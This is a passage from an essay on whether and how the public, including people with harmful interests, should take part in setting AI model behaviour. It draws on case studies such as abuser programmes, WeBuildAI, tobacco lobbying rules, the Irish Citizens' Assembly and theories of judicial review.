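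They could not decide everything themselves. The university's ethics committee had barred the two groups from any contact with each other and would not negotiate. Staff helped plan the sessions and challenged anything that played down the violence before it could reach the newcomers. For example, some of the men wanted to represent their violent past selves as separate characters. A facilitator objected that this could let them avoid taking responsibility for what they had done, and one of the men agreed. When another man called his violence a "mistake", the staff corrected him.

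The victims did not join the sessions. About a third of the men were still with the partner they had abused. The charity offered every current or former partner support through a separate safety service, which also checked on her wellbeing. The men knew that taking part would not affect their progress on the programme unless they revealed something that put someone at risk.

The newcomers found the messages encouraging, and one said he felt he was looking into his own future. Bellini and colleagues concluded that people can use recorded objects to support others they must not meet. They also thought the ban on contact had drawbacks. Staff pointed out that these programmes normally rely on men holding one another to account in supervised groups, and the men who made the objects may have missed out on the satisfaction of seeing them help anyone. Moderation made the messages safer but a little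 less authentic, and one newcomer joked that the staff might have recorded them in funny voices. The study did not measure whether any of the men became less violent, so we can learn more from it about how to run such a process than about whether it protects anyone.

### Evidence and authority

*Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) pooled this study with six others, covering 152 abusive partners. The men admitted fairly readily to destroying a partner's device, sending her threats and spying on her, which other men on the programmes tended to regard as acceptable. Many of those who confessed said they had acted in the heat of the moment or to keep their partner safe, but many also described what had helped them to stop.

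Men who have used technology to control their partners can tell designers which features they used and what might have discouraged them. This is useful because companies often build their defences against strangers who want money, rather than against people who want control over someone they know well. But if designers let these men vote on whether a man may read his girlfriend's messages, the men would probably vote to allow it.

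A designer can treat what someone tells her as *evidence*, which she weighs by whether it is true and useful and can check against other sources. She can also treat it as *authority*, which means it counts towards the decision because that person is entitled to a say. A burglar can give a locksmith excellent evidence about which locks are easy to pick, but he has no authority over how strong his neighbours' locks should be.

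A person can have authority on one question and offer only evidence on another. The men on the programme decided what to reveal about their own lives. Their views on what would help a newcomer were evidence, which the staff could compare with their own experience. The men had no authority over their partners' safety. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several motives for participation, including giving power to people who have less of it and learning from what participants know. A company can talk to men who make fake nudes in order to learn from them, without aiming to give them power.

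The number of participants also matters differently. If one man shows the company how he got round its filter, the company has learned about the loophole. A thousand more men who use it add only a rough idea of how widely it is used, and their number does not justify leaving it open.

Evidence from people who do harm needs careful handling, because they may lie or flatter themselves. Facilitators told Bellini they feared that men would learn new forms of abuse from one another in the sessions. Bellini notes that no study has shown that bringing abusers together automatically raises the risk, but this does not show that it is safe. The programmes also base their teaching materials on survivors' accounts, so the men's version is never the only one. A company could separately interview people who misuse its photo tool and compare their accounts with those of the women in the pictures.

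### Sharing out donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, participants had authority in a more literal sense, because computer models of their views voted on their behalf. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff chose the recipient of each donation, and a fifth of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

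Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight ways, including travel time, local poverty and how long they had waited since their last delivery. Software then fitted a scoring rule to the answers:

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

Here $x$ lists a recipient's characteristics, $\beta_i$ contains the weights person $i$ seems to give them, and $\mu_i(x)$ is the recipient's score. Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each characteristic. Of the 15 who saw both versions, ten preferred the one the software had learned and five preferred their own. When a donation came in, each participant's model would rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count would combine the rankings. A staff member would then choose from the top twelve.

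Nearly all the participants wanted some groups to count for more than others. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals and divided each group's share equally among its members:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

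Participants gave the staff the most weight because they understood the whole operation, and donors the least because they are not involved after the food leaves. These weights depend more on knowledge and involvement than on stakes, so they differ from those Brighouse and Fleurbaey would assign. A dispatcher can give better evidence than a volunteer about driving times, but this does not obviously entitle her to five times the say over how much poverty should matter.

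The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The lack of contact details is a practical obstacle, which the researchers hoped to overcome later. The other reason is weaker, because people who rely on a food pantry can say whether the food arrives spoiled, or whether they can cook it, without knowing how it got there.

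Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Typical (median) poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical (median) distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This is a good result, but it comes from a simulation, and the voting may not explain all of it. Staff tended to think of organisations they had served recently, so any method that considered every recipient would have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random spread it even more evenly than the voting-based algorithm did. But random choice did not favour poorer areas, so the algorithm's improvement there probably does reflect what the participants wanted. Lee and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with one designed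 by the staff alone.

They did not show participants a recipient's address or type, such as shelter or food pantry, because these details might hint at the race, sex or age of the people it served and invite prejudiced answers. Harsanyi and Dworkin wanted to remove hostile preferences after people had expressed them, which requires guessing at motives. Withholding details that could prompt prejudice would be useful elsewhere because it avoids this guessing, at least when the decision doesn't depend on them.

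### What the critics say

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participation to make its plans look legitimate. City planners, for instance, may hold the workshop that a permit requires and then ignore what residents told them. Sloane and colleagues also note that people already take part in machine learning through unpaid work, such as labelling pictures to prove they are human. They want companies to ask for consent, offer payment and build long-term partnerships with the communities they affect.

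A company can address part of this problem by announcing in advance which decisions are open and explaining afterwards why it rejected demands. The union in Örebro had a stronger defence, because it learned from its own investigation what the project groups were leaving out. But in collective alignment, a company could deal sincerely with its participants, do exactly what they asked, and so use their consent as cover for harming somebody else, and neither remedy would prevent this.

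Sloane and colleagues doubt that a profit-making company can ever design a truly just product. If they are right, that is a reason for outsiders to regulate companies more closely, but it gives a company's staff no reason to stop asking people what they need.

Birhane and colleagues are more concerned with power. In the 1920s, British officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial government look like participation. Birhane and colleagues contrast this with the Māori speakers who recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, then refused to let outside companies have the data. The speakers could refuse because they held the data the companies wanted. The woman in the photo has no such leverage over a user who already has her picture. Inviting her to a workshop will not give her any, so the company or the law would have to create a right of refusal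 for her.

They also argue that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. They are right about authority, since a thousand survey respondents have no mandate to make rules for everybody else. But most legislatures have not addressed most of what chatbots do, and a company has to choose some behaviour in the meantime. Consultation can help it choose better, as long as the company doesn't cite the result as a reason for elected governments not to regulate.

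The third criticism concerns the options people are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the city's public schools and an algorithm gave them the best match it could. The school board had hoped for fairer access and more mixed classrooms, but segregation worsened, and in 2018 the board voted to redesign the system. Parents without a car could not realistically choose a school across town. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they could not express by ranking existing schools. The district gave priority to children from areas with the weakest schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still ended up in schools with few resources.

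Suppose a company asks women to rank three ways of labelling fake nudes. A woman who wants the tool to refuse to make them can rank all three honestly, but the company won't learn that from her ranking. OpenAI's survey partly addressed this problem by letting participants add their own criteria. Robertson and Salehi suggest public discussion and other ways for people to state their priorities. They accept that rankings can work well when participants have roughly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI in support. WeBuildAI is a weak example of equal power, though, because each member of staff had five times as many votes as a food pantry, and the people eating the food had none.

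### From a repair shop to a chatbot

A company could recruit a few hundred chatbot users for a year of workshops, though not all of the hundreds of millions who use the largest chatbots. The range of things a chatbot does is a bigger obstacle. WeBuildAI dealt with one kind of decision and eight characteristics, and Lee and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to adapt the method to hundreds. Chatbot users also have little of what the repair workers in Örebro had, and infants have none of it. Those workers shared a workplace and a union, and a law made their employer negotiate.

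*The Right to AI* (2025) suggests combining local control with common standards. A school might decide how its chatbot helps with homework, for example, while a rule against sexualised pictures of pupils applied in every school. This would let people take part in detailed decisions when they are the ones affected. The paper also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, so a company should probably consult less often, and on decisions it is prepared to change.

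Several of the other lessons take no more work to apply as a product grows. Listing the roles of people whom a photo tool could hurt takes about the same effort whether the tool has a thousand users or a hundred million. Interviews with a few dozen people who have misused the tool could improve its safeguards for everyone.

The union's demand for an investigation at the employer's expense would also work well for AI. An AI company could pay a children's charity to hire its own researchers to test a new feature before launch, with the right to publish whatever they found. The charity would then not have to rely on the company's account of the risks, as the union had to rely on the employer's in the project groups. The researchers would need access to the model and some data on how people use it, which companies are often reluctant to give.

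## Should a group with a harmful interest be excluded, heard or given a vote?

The abusive men who made recordings for newcomers chose what to reveal about their own lives, but they had no say over their partners' safety. A company consulting the public about an AI model can draw similar lines. It can give people who want something harmful any of five roles, listed here from the least powerful to the most:

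| Role | What the group gets | Main risk for absent parties |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Nothing | The company misses what the group knows, and the group looks for influence elsewhere |
| Witness | A hearing | A skilled speaker misleads the people who decide |
| Advisory member | A seat while others draft the options | The group keeps a protective option off the ballot |
| Voter | A share of the decision | A large or well-organised group wins |
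| Holder of a veto | The power to block a change | The group preserves a harmful rule that everyone else wants to end |

Neither witnesses nor advisers can vote, but advisers usually have more influence because they stay while the group words the options, whereas witnesses leave after answering questions. An adviser who wants an image tool to undress strangers could argue that the ballot should cover only how to label the pictures. The other participants might then vote conscientiously but have no chance to reject such pictures altogether.

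### Keeping the tobacco industry out

The best-known case of deliberate exclusion comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In November 2008 the treaty's members adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, whose first principle is that the industry's interests are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" with public health. Tobacco companies make money from an addictive product that kills people. Experts who examined the industry's documents had also concluded that it spent years trying to subvert health policy.

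Under the WHO guidelines, tobacco companies can still supply evidence, but they cannot advise on health policy, let alone vote on it. Officials may meet them only when this is strictly necessary to regulate them, and preferably in public. Governments should require the companies to hand over information about their production, marketing and lobbying, but should not accept draft laws from the industry or let its employees join any committee or advisory group that sets health policy.

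Most governments have followed this advice only in part. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations, using measures in place by January 2015. On average, countries had acted on 16% of them, even counting partial action. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many governments reported poorly and few answered the researchers' emails. New measures typically covered only the health ministry, which left companies free to lobby the finance ministry instead. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reported that scores had worsened in 46 of 100 countries over two years and improved in 34. Campaigners against the industry compile that index, so its scores may need independent confirmation.

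It is harder to tell whether exclusion works. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, compared an earlier edition of the index with later policies and smoking rates in 30 countries. An extra ten points of interference, on a scale of 100, was associated with a tobacco-control score about 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 6 to 29, and a daily smoking rate 1.7 percentage points higher. In another analysis, the link with policy was weaker and not statistically significant. In a repeat with 72 countries, the link with policy remained, but the link with smoking fell just short of significance. These are all correlations, and a country where many people smoke may tolerate lobbyists and pass weak laws for the same reason, so the figures don't show how much a government gains by refusing to meet the industry.

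### From an industry to a group of people

The argument for Article 5.3 depends on features of tobacco companies that citizens mostly lack. A cigarette company has one overriding interest and could hardly stay in business without it. A man who wants fake nudes may stop wanting them, and he also has views on medical advice, privacy and his children's homework. The guidelines keep tobacco employees off certain committees, but they don't take away anyone's vote in an election or restrict smokers.

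Excluding men who would like to undress a colleague is also harder in practice than excluding the tobacco industry. A government can find out who works for a tobacco company, but nobody has a list of these men. A company that wanted to exclude them would have to guess who they were from their survey answers or their use of the product, and they would soon learn to hide what they wanted.

The reasoning applies much better to firms that sell apps for making fake nudes. It also applies to the company holding the consultation. When xAI restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, it gained a financial reason to keep a feature that people wanted for harmful purposes. A developer in that position writes the consultation questions while having a commercial interest in the answers. A country following Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty would not ask a cigarette manufacturer to run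 its consultation on cigarette advertising.

### Witnesses at the Irish Citizens' Assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018, let campaigners speak but not vote. Its first topic was Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which voters had added in 1983 through the Eighth Amendment. The article gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and ruled out abortion in nearly all circumstances.

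A polling company recruited the Citizens' Assembly's 99 members at random, with quotas for age, gender, social class and region. The Assembly's *Selection of Members* records that recruiters asked candidates twice whether they had ever campaigned, or intended to campaign, for an interest group on any of the assembly's topics. Anyone who answered yes could not join. The organisers reasoned that such groups could make submissions instead. The rule applied only to campaigning, so someone who had merely voiced strong opinions about abortion could still become a member.

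The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, and the members discussed a random sample of 300. The members also suggested groups to hear from, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, made the final choice, aiming for balance. Seventeen groups each spoke for ten minutes and took questions on 5 March 2017, according to the Citizens' Assembly (2017). For most of the day, the speakers alternated between opponents and supporters of legal abortion. The day before, members had listened to recordings of six women whom the law had directly affected.

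Laffoy later described the votes to a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament:

| Recommendation | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Do not keep Article 40.3.3 in full | 87% |
| Replace or amend the article | 56% |
| Replace it with a clause letting parliament legislate on abortion | 57% |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reason | 64% |

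Members also voted on 12 grounds for abortion. Support ranged from 72% for socio-economic reasons to 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life. The Irish Times reported in *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* that the first ballot was 79 to 12. With about 90 people voting, six members changing sides would have reversed the second result, so even a few committed campaigners could have affected it.

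The members had votes, but the assembly could only advise. Laffoy told the committee that the assembly's recommendations were "just that", and that the constitution gave the people the final decision. Voters repealed the article by about two to one in a 2018 referendum.

Some witnesses distrusted the process. Family & Life (2017), a pro-life group, told the assembly that it had always had "grave reservations" and suspected the government of wanting to ease the way to a referendum. A spokeswoman for another pro-life group called the assembly a "bigger farce than many predicted", a charge the assembly's organisers answered in The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly rejects claims of 'pre-determined outcome'*. A newspaper poll from March 2017 offers some reassurance about the first vote, since it found that 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was, close to the 13% of members who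 did. The comparison does not show whether the hearings were balanced.

### A dispute about who the third parties are

The two sides also disagreed about whether abortion affects a third party with standing. In January 2017 two ethicists addressed the members on this question. Helen Watt, in *The Moral Status of the Foetus*, argued that a human being exists from fertilisation and has an interest in their own future, even before they can take an interest in anything. Watt added that newborns also have many interests they don't understand, and that other people should respect those interests.

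Bobbie Farsides, in *The moral status of the human fetus*, argued that people may never agree on the fetus's moral status. Some believe it begins at conception, while others think it grows during pregnancy or depends on the ability to feel pain. Farsides concluded that the law should not impose the most restrictive of these views on women who reject it, though women who accept it would remain free to act on it.

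The campaign groups were similarly divided. The Pro Life Campaign argued in *The 8th Amendment* (2017) that every human being, born or unborn, has equal value and that the law should protect them all. Amnesty International argued in its *Presentation to the Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) that international human rights law does not apply before birth, but it accepted that states may protect foetal interests.

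On Watt's view, a demand for legal abortion sets back the interests of an absent party, while on Farsides's, the ban forced women to live by a contested belief about when moral status begins. An organiser who excluded one side for having a harmful interest would have had to decide which view was right before the first session, although the members were meeting partly to consider that question. The Irish rule avoided the problem by treating campaigners on both sides alike.

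A company will often face easier cases, since hardly anyone denies that the woman in a photo is a person with interests. But the dispute over whether animals and future people have standing can be as deep as the one in Dublin, and a company that labels one side harmful at the outset may be assuming the answer to that dispute.

### Militant democracy and its critics

The best-known argument for excluding people altogether comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist working in the United States, who watched fascist parties use elections and free speech to destroy the systems that guaranteed them. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he called for democracies to defend themselves. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, quote his view that "constitutional scruples" could no longer stand in the way of restricting democratic rights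 to save them. The measures he proposed included banning parties. In the second part of the article, he gave Finland, which had faced extremists on both left and right, as an example of what such measures could achieve.

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a society which tolerated everyone, including people determined to end tolerance, would eventually lose its tolerance. But he also thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved the right to use force against people who refused to argue and answered with fists or pistols.

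Both men worried about groups that would end the democratic process. Most people with a harmful demand do not want that. The man who wants a fake nude would happily take part in next year's survey. Popper's test would apply to him only if he did something like threaten the women in an online deliberation until they left, in which case the company should certainly remove him.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against silencing people in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why their own view is right. A company that refused to hear from users of its photo tool might never learn that its filter also blocks medical illustrations or a photographer's ordinary beach pictures. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities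 could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument supports a right to be heard, as a witness is, but does not by itself support a right to vote on what happens to somebody else.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the hope that enough discussion will produce agreement. In her view, conflict is a permanent part of politics, and democracy works by turning enemies into adversaries who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part. People with no legitimate outlet for a conflict may pursue it in more dangerous ways. Mouffe still accepts excluding people who reject the basic institutions of democracy, but she wants their opponents to defend the exclusion as a political decision instead of treating those people as evil.

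The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that because people are biased towards their own interests and often wrong about other people's, a society has to treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. An equal vote does this. If a society takes away a man's vote because others think badly of his opinions, it tells him publicly that his judgement counts for less. But Christiano also holds that a majority loses its authority when it uses its votes to deny others their equal standing. Under his theory, the man therefore has a vote on most questions, but he and his friends may not vote away a woman's control over her own body or image.

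Whoever holds the power to exclude might also misuse it. An AI company might be tempted to describe its most persistent critics as disruptive, and few outsiders would know enough to object. Loewenstein himself used the phrase "authoritarian democracy", and *Democratising militant democracy?* (The Loop) traces many of the difficulties with militant democracy to Loewenstein's failure to give it a systematic moral justification. *Democracy constrained or militant* (Croce, 2024) argues that militant democracy is a form of conservatism that can damage democracy. Bans can also fail. Turkey's constitutional court closed the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, and a party founded by some of its former politicians won the general election of 2002.

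### Refusing a demand without excluding the person

The case for exclusion is much weaker if the company can reject the demand and still include the person, as Quong's view of unreasonable citizens would suggest. If the company excluded the man who wants fake nudes, it would lose his answers on everything else, and other participants might still make the same demand.

A company can also ask a participant to step aside from one decision, as a judge does when a case involves a relative. Someone who owns shares in an app that makes fake nudes could sit out the session on photo editing and return for the rest. The company could base this on share ownership, which it can check, without judging the person's character.

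Conduct is a better reason than opinion for removing someone entirely. A participant who harasses others, lies about his identity or submits the same answers under twenty names interferes with other people's participation, whatever he wants.

### Fake crowds

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal *net neutrality*, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and an investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

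About 8.5 million of the fake comments on net neutrality came from a campaign secretly funded by the broadband industry, which paid firms more than $4 million to collect public support. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Another 9.3 million fake comments came from the other side. One college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of these, a figure also given in The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Counting the comments would mainly have shown officials which side was more effective at faking them.

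The law requires American agencies to consider the relevant points that people raise, and they are not supposed to decide by counting comments. Courts expect an answer to any significant point, even if only one person raised it. A thousand copies of a letter add no new arguments. The people who write in also choose to do so, so they are a poor sample of the public even when they are all real people.

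In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, flag computer-generated ones, and let people report comments falsely submitted in their name. The Conference treated genuine mass campaigns as legitimate but deliberately took no position on how much their numbers should count. One of its senior fellows, Randolph May, warned against treating the comment process as a "plebiscite". Another, Mendelson (2021), insisted that ordinary people's views are often useful to agencies and asked the Conference not to imply otherwise.

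Mendelson is partly right, because the number of comments is sometimes informative. If 50,000 women write to say that nobody may undress them in a photo, each letter adds information because it refuses permission for a different woman's pictures. The same number of letters from users who enjoy the feature would show the company only that it is popular.

Grouping identical comments will also work less well than it did in 2017, since a language model can word every fake differently. A company can protect itself better by choosing participants at random and refusing volunteers, as the Irish assembly did, but it still needs to check how they are recruited. In January 2018, nine months after the abortion votes, seven people attended an assembly meeting on how Ireland holds referendums after a recruiter brought them in outside the agreed process, the Irish Examiner reported in *Citizens' Assembly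 chair rejects criticism of 8th report*. Because those seven were among the 99 people taking part, the assembly considered the results of some close votes uncertain, Farrell and colleagues note.

### Roles for the photo tool

For the image tool, the company could recruit a random sample of adults and let them vote on most questions, such as how the tool should label its pictures or handle photos of politicians. Some of these adults will privately want fake nudes. The company doesn't need to identify them, as long as it never holds a vote on whether the tool may undress people without their permission.

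Users who want the feature could appear as witnesses, along with women whose photos strangers have altered. Participants could ask the users why they want the pictures and whether they would accept images of invented people instead, as some probably would. Staff should hear separately and in private from men who have used such tools to humiliate someone, because a woman who has been through this should not have to sit opposite them, and a public session could teach other people how to do it.

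Advisory seats should go to people who know the harm well, such as a lawyer who represents victims or someone from a charity that helps them. They would see the draft questions and could object if an option was missing. Firms that sell apps for making fake nudes should be treated roughly as Article 5.3 treats tobacco companies. The AI company should deal with them only when it needs information from them, and should publish a record of what they said.

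Each woman would have a veto over sexual edits of her own photos, but not of anyone else's. An actress who wants to license a nude scene could permit it even if a thousand other women refused. Like the vetoes discussed earlier, this one works only if refusal is the default, because most women will never know that somebody has uploaded their picture.

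## Who decides what counts as harm, and what makes the limits legitimate?

The plan for the photo tool doesn't let the public vote on whether the tool may undress someone in a photo without her permission. Whoever wrote that rule has already decided the question people were arguing about, so the vote covers only the remaining questions. A company could also exclude erotica or veal recipes from the vote, then consult the public at length about everything else.

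This is the hardest objection to fixed limits, and it is largely correct. But a company that puts everything to the vote has also made a decision beforehand, which is to leave absent parties with whatever protection the participants happen to offer. Either way, the company owes a justification to the people who must live with the result.

Constitutional lawyers have spent decades on a similar problem. In the United States and many other countries, judges can strike down a law that an elected legislature has passed if they think it violates someone's rights.

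### Ely on people the process shuts out

The American lawyer John Hart Ely wanted judges to have this power without acting as moral philosophers. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) argues that judges should keep the political process open, for example by protecting free speech and the vote, and protect minorities whom that process leaves out. He leaves other choices between values to elected politicians.

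Ely starts from the idea that representatives should govern in everyone's interest. A majority can vote out politicians who mistreat it, but it may reward politicians who mistreat only a minority. Elections may therefore fail to protect minorities. Judges are well placed to provide that protection because they don't need the majority's votes.

Ely also considered people with no vote at all. The American constitution stops a state from treating visitors from other states worse than its own residents, and early court rulings stopped states from taxing outside goods more heavily than local ones. These rules tie the interests of outsiders to those of people who can vote. Ely compares this to the old idea of *virtual representation*, which the British had used to defend taxing the American colonies, pointing out that Manchester elected nobody to Parliament either. Daniel Dulany of Maryland replied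 that a tax on Manchester also fell on people who could vote, whereas a tax that ruined the colonies might be popular in England.

A company could try this with the photo tool by requiring anyone who edits other people's pictures to allow the same edits to their own. Some users would lose interest. But many men would willingly agree because few strangers would want to undress them. Much like English voters taxing the colonies, they would be imposing a burden they mostly don't bear. The approach fails completely for erotica, since no adult can share a toddler's risk.

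Where tying outsiders' interests to those of participants doesn't work, Ely's reasoning supports protecting the outsiders directly. The company then needs to know who has been shut out, though it need not claim to know better than the public about morality in general. Ely's theory can't always determine who has been shut out. In a 1973 article on abortion, Ely remarked that few women sat in American legislatures but no fetuses did. Whether excluding a fetus or a pig is a failure of representation depends on whether it is someone to represent.

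### Dworkin on rights as part of democracy

Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, thought Ely had conceded too much by treating democracy as little more than majority rule. On Dworkin's account, people govern themselves together only if each has a part in the decision, the decision shows equal concern for everyone's interests, and each stays free to make up their own mind about how to live. A majority that lets everyone vote and then takes everything for itself has therefore failed to create a democracy, and a right that stops it from doing so takes nothing away from democracy.

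Dworkin argues that judges should leave a majority's decision alone if it rests on a good-faith view of what equal concern requires, even if the majority is wrong about justice. They should step in when the decision reflects prejudice or partisanship. Participants who disagree honestly about how strict an age check should be would pass this test. A vote to let users undress strangers would pass only if somebody could explain how it took the strangers' interests as seriously as the users'.

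In this theory, though, a democracy owes equal concern to its *members*. It may also protect others, for instance by conserving resources for future people, as long as it doesn't burden some members so heavily that it denies them equal concern. Dworkin allowed that some animals might be persons in the philosophical sense but not in constitutional law. His argument therefore gives the woman in the photo a strong claim to protection. It allows a company to protect pigs, but participants who voted against protecting them would not have betrayed democracy.

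### Waldron on voting about rights

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that judges should not have the final word on what rights people have. In a free society, he says, people disagree reasonably about their rights, and so do judges. He imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision asking why these people should decide, and why they did not give more weight to those who share the citizen's view.

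A legislature has fairly good answers. The citizen had an equal vote in choosing its members, and the members' votes then counted equally in the decision. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court can say only that elected politicians chose them. They also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, sometimes by five to four, although they represent nobody. Waldron also does not think judges protect rights more reliably than legislatures do. In the 1960s Britain's Parliament debated and passed liberal reforms on abortion and homosexuality without a court forcing it to.

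Waldron replies to Dworkin that no political system would be legitimate if its members first had to hold the correct view of one another's rights. He thinks it is enough that they take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what the rights are. He argues that losing a vote is not in itself oppression, but he worries when the people who lose are also the people whose rights are at stake. He says this is rarer than critics suppose. For example, many American men support abortion rights, and many women oppose them.

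His argument depends on four stated assumptions: the society has a democracy that works reasonably well, with a legislature that all adults elect; it has independent courts; most of its people care about individual and minority rights; and their disagreements about those rights are sincere.

A company's consultation fails the first of these. Nobody elected the thousand people who answered the survey, and the women in the photos had no part in choosing them. The company also has no internal court. The public may well care about minority rights, although *In Defense of Judicial Review*, a reply to Waldron, cites opinion research that finds Americans ambivalent about individual rights. And a man who votes for a feature because he plans to use it on a colleague is not giving a sincere opinion about her rights.

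Waldron accepts that his argument does not hold when its assumptions fail, but he adds that this does not by itself justify giving the decision to judges, who may be as prejudiced as everyone else. There is more reason for caution with a company, because its executives answer to its owners and may profit from the decision. Ely quotes James Madison's warning that a power independent of society "may as well espouse the unjust views of the major" party as protect the minority.

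So neither the participants nor the company can claim a right to decide everything. Where a democratic legislature has set limits, the company should follow them. Until a legislature acts, the company can reasonably set a limit against serious harm, as long as it gives its reasons and lets others review them.

### What happened when public preferences met a limit

Dworkin persuaded Waldron that majority voting is sometimes inappropriate. For example, the passengers of an overloaded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard. Waldron still thinks they may vote between general rules, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. But if the boat holds one old man and nine young people, a vote for the second rule is a vote to throw him overboard.

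In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, visitors decided who should die when a driverless car's brakes failed. In nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured people of high social status, such as executives, over homeless people.

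A German government commission had already ruled out most of this in a June 2017 ethics code for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the code forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It allows manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but it forbids those who create the risks of driving from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them. The woman in the photo could appeal to the same principle.

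Awad and colleagues did not think officials had to follow the survey, but they warned that officials who gave children no special protection would have to explain why and could expect a backlash. In 2021 Germany's parliament wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal features into its law on autonomous driving. Experts had drafted the ban, but elected politicians approved it, which gives a German who disagrees with it a reasonable answer to Waldron's first question.

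The clash may also be smaller than it looks. The visitors were volunteers, a large share of them young men, and the survey made them choose a victim, so they could not give the German commission's answer of treating both sides equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in 2020, most people chose it for features such as sex and social status.

The limit left the public more room in a study of kidney exchanges. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements only to break ties. They had not asked anyone whether two favoured patients should come before three others, so they did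 not let the answers reduce the number of transplants.

They first asked 100 people which features of a patient should count, and kept the three named most often. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). People chose the healthy young light drinker in 94% of his comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6% of his.

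In simulations, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without these judgements. Every type of patient had roughly that chance of a match without them, but when they were included, the algorithm matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all the difference affected patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

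This partly answers the complaint that input within limits decides only minor matters, since using it to break ties made a large difference. It also means that a limit can protect the number of lives saved and still leave a 70-year-old's chance of a kidney dependent on respondents' preferences. A rule like the German one would have excluded age from the comparisons. Doctors may have a medical reason to consider age, because a younger patient may get more years from a kidney, but the comparisons did not record whether respondents had that in mind. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights on real patients, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons in setting them.

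### Where limits can come from

A company looking for limits has four main sources, none of which is enough alone:

| Source | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | Standards that most governments have accepted, such as privacy | Broad wording, little on future people and almost nothing on animals |
| National law | Rules from a legislature, with courts to enforce them | Varies by country, often arrives late, and may itself be oppressive |
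| Company policy | Speed and detail | The company judges its own case |
| A separate public process | Limits from people who don't sell or use the product | Somebody has to choose them, and infants are absent again |

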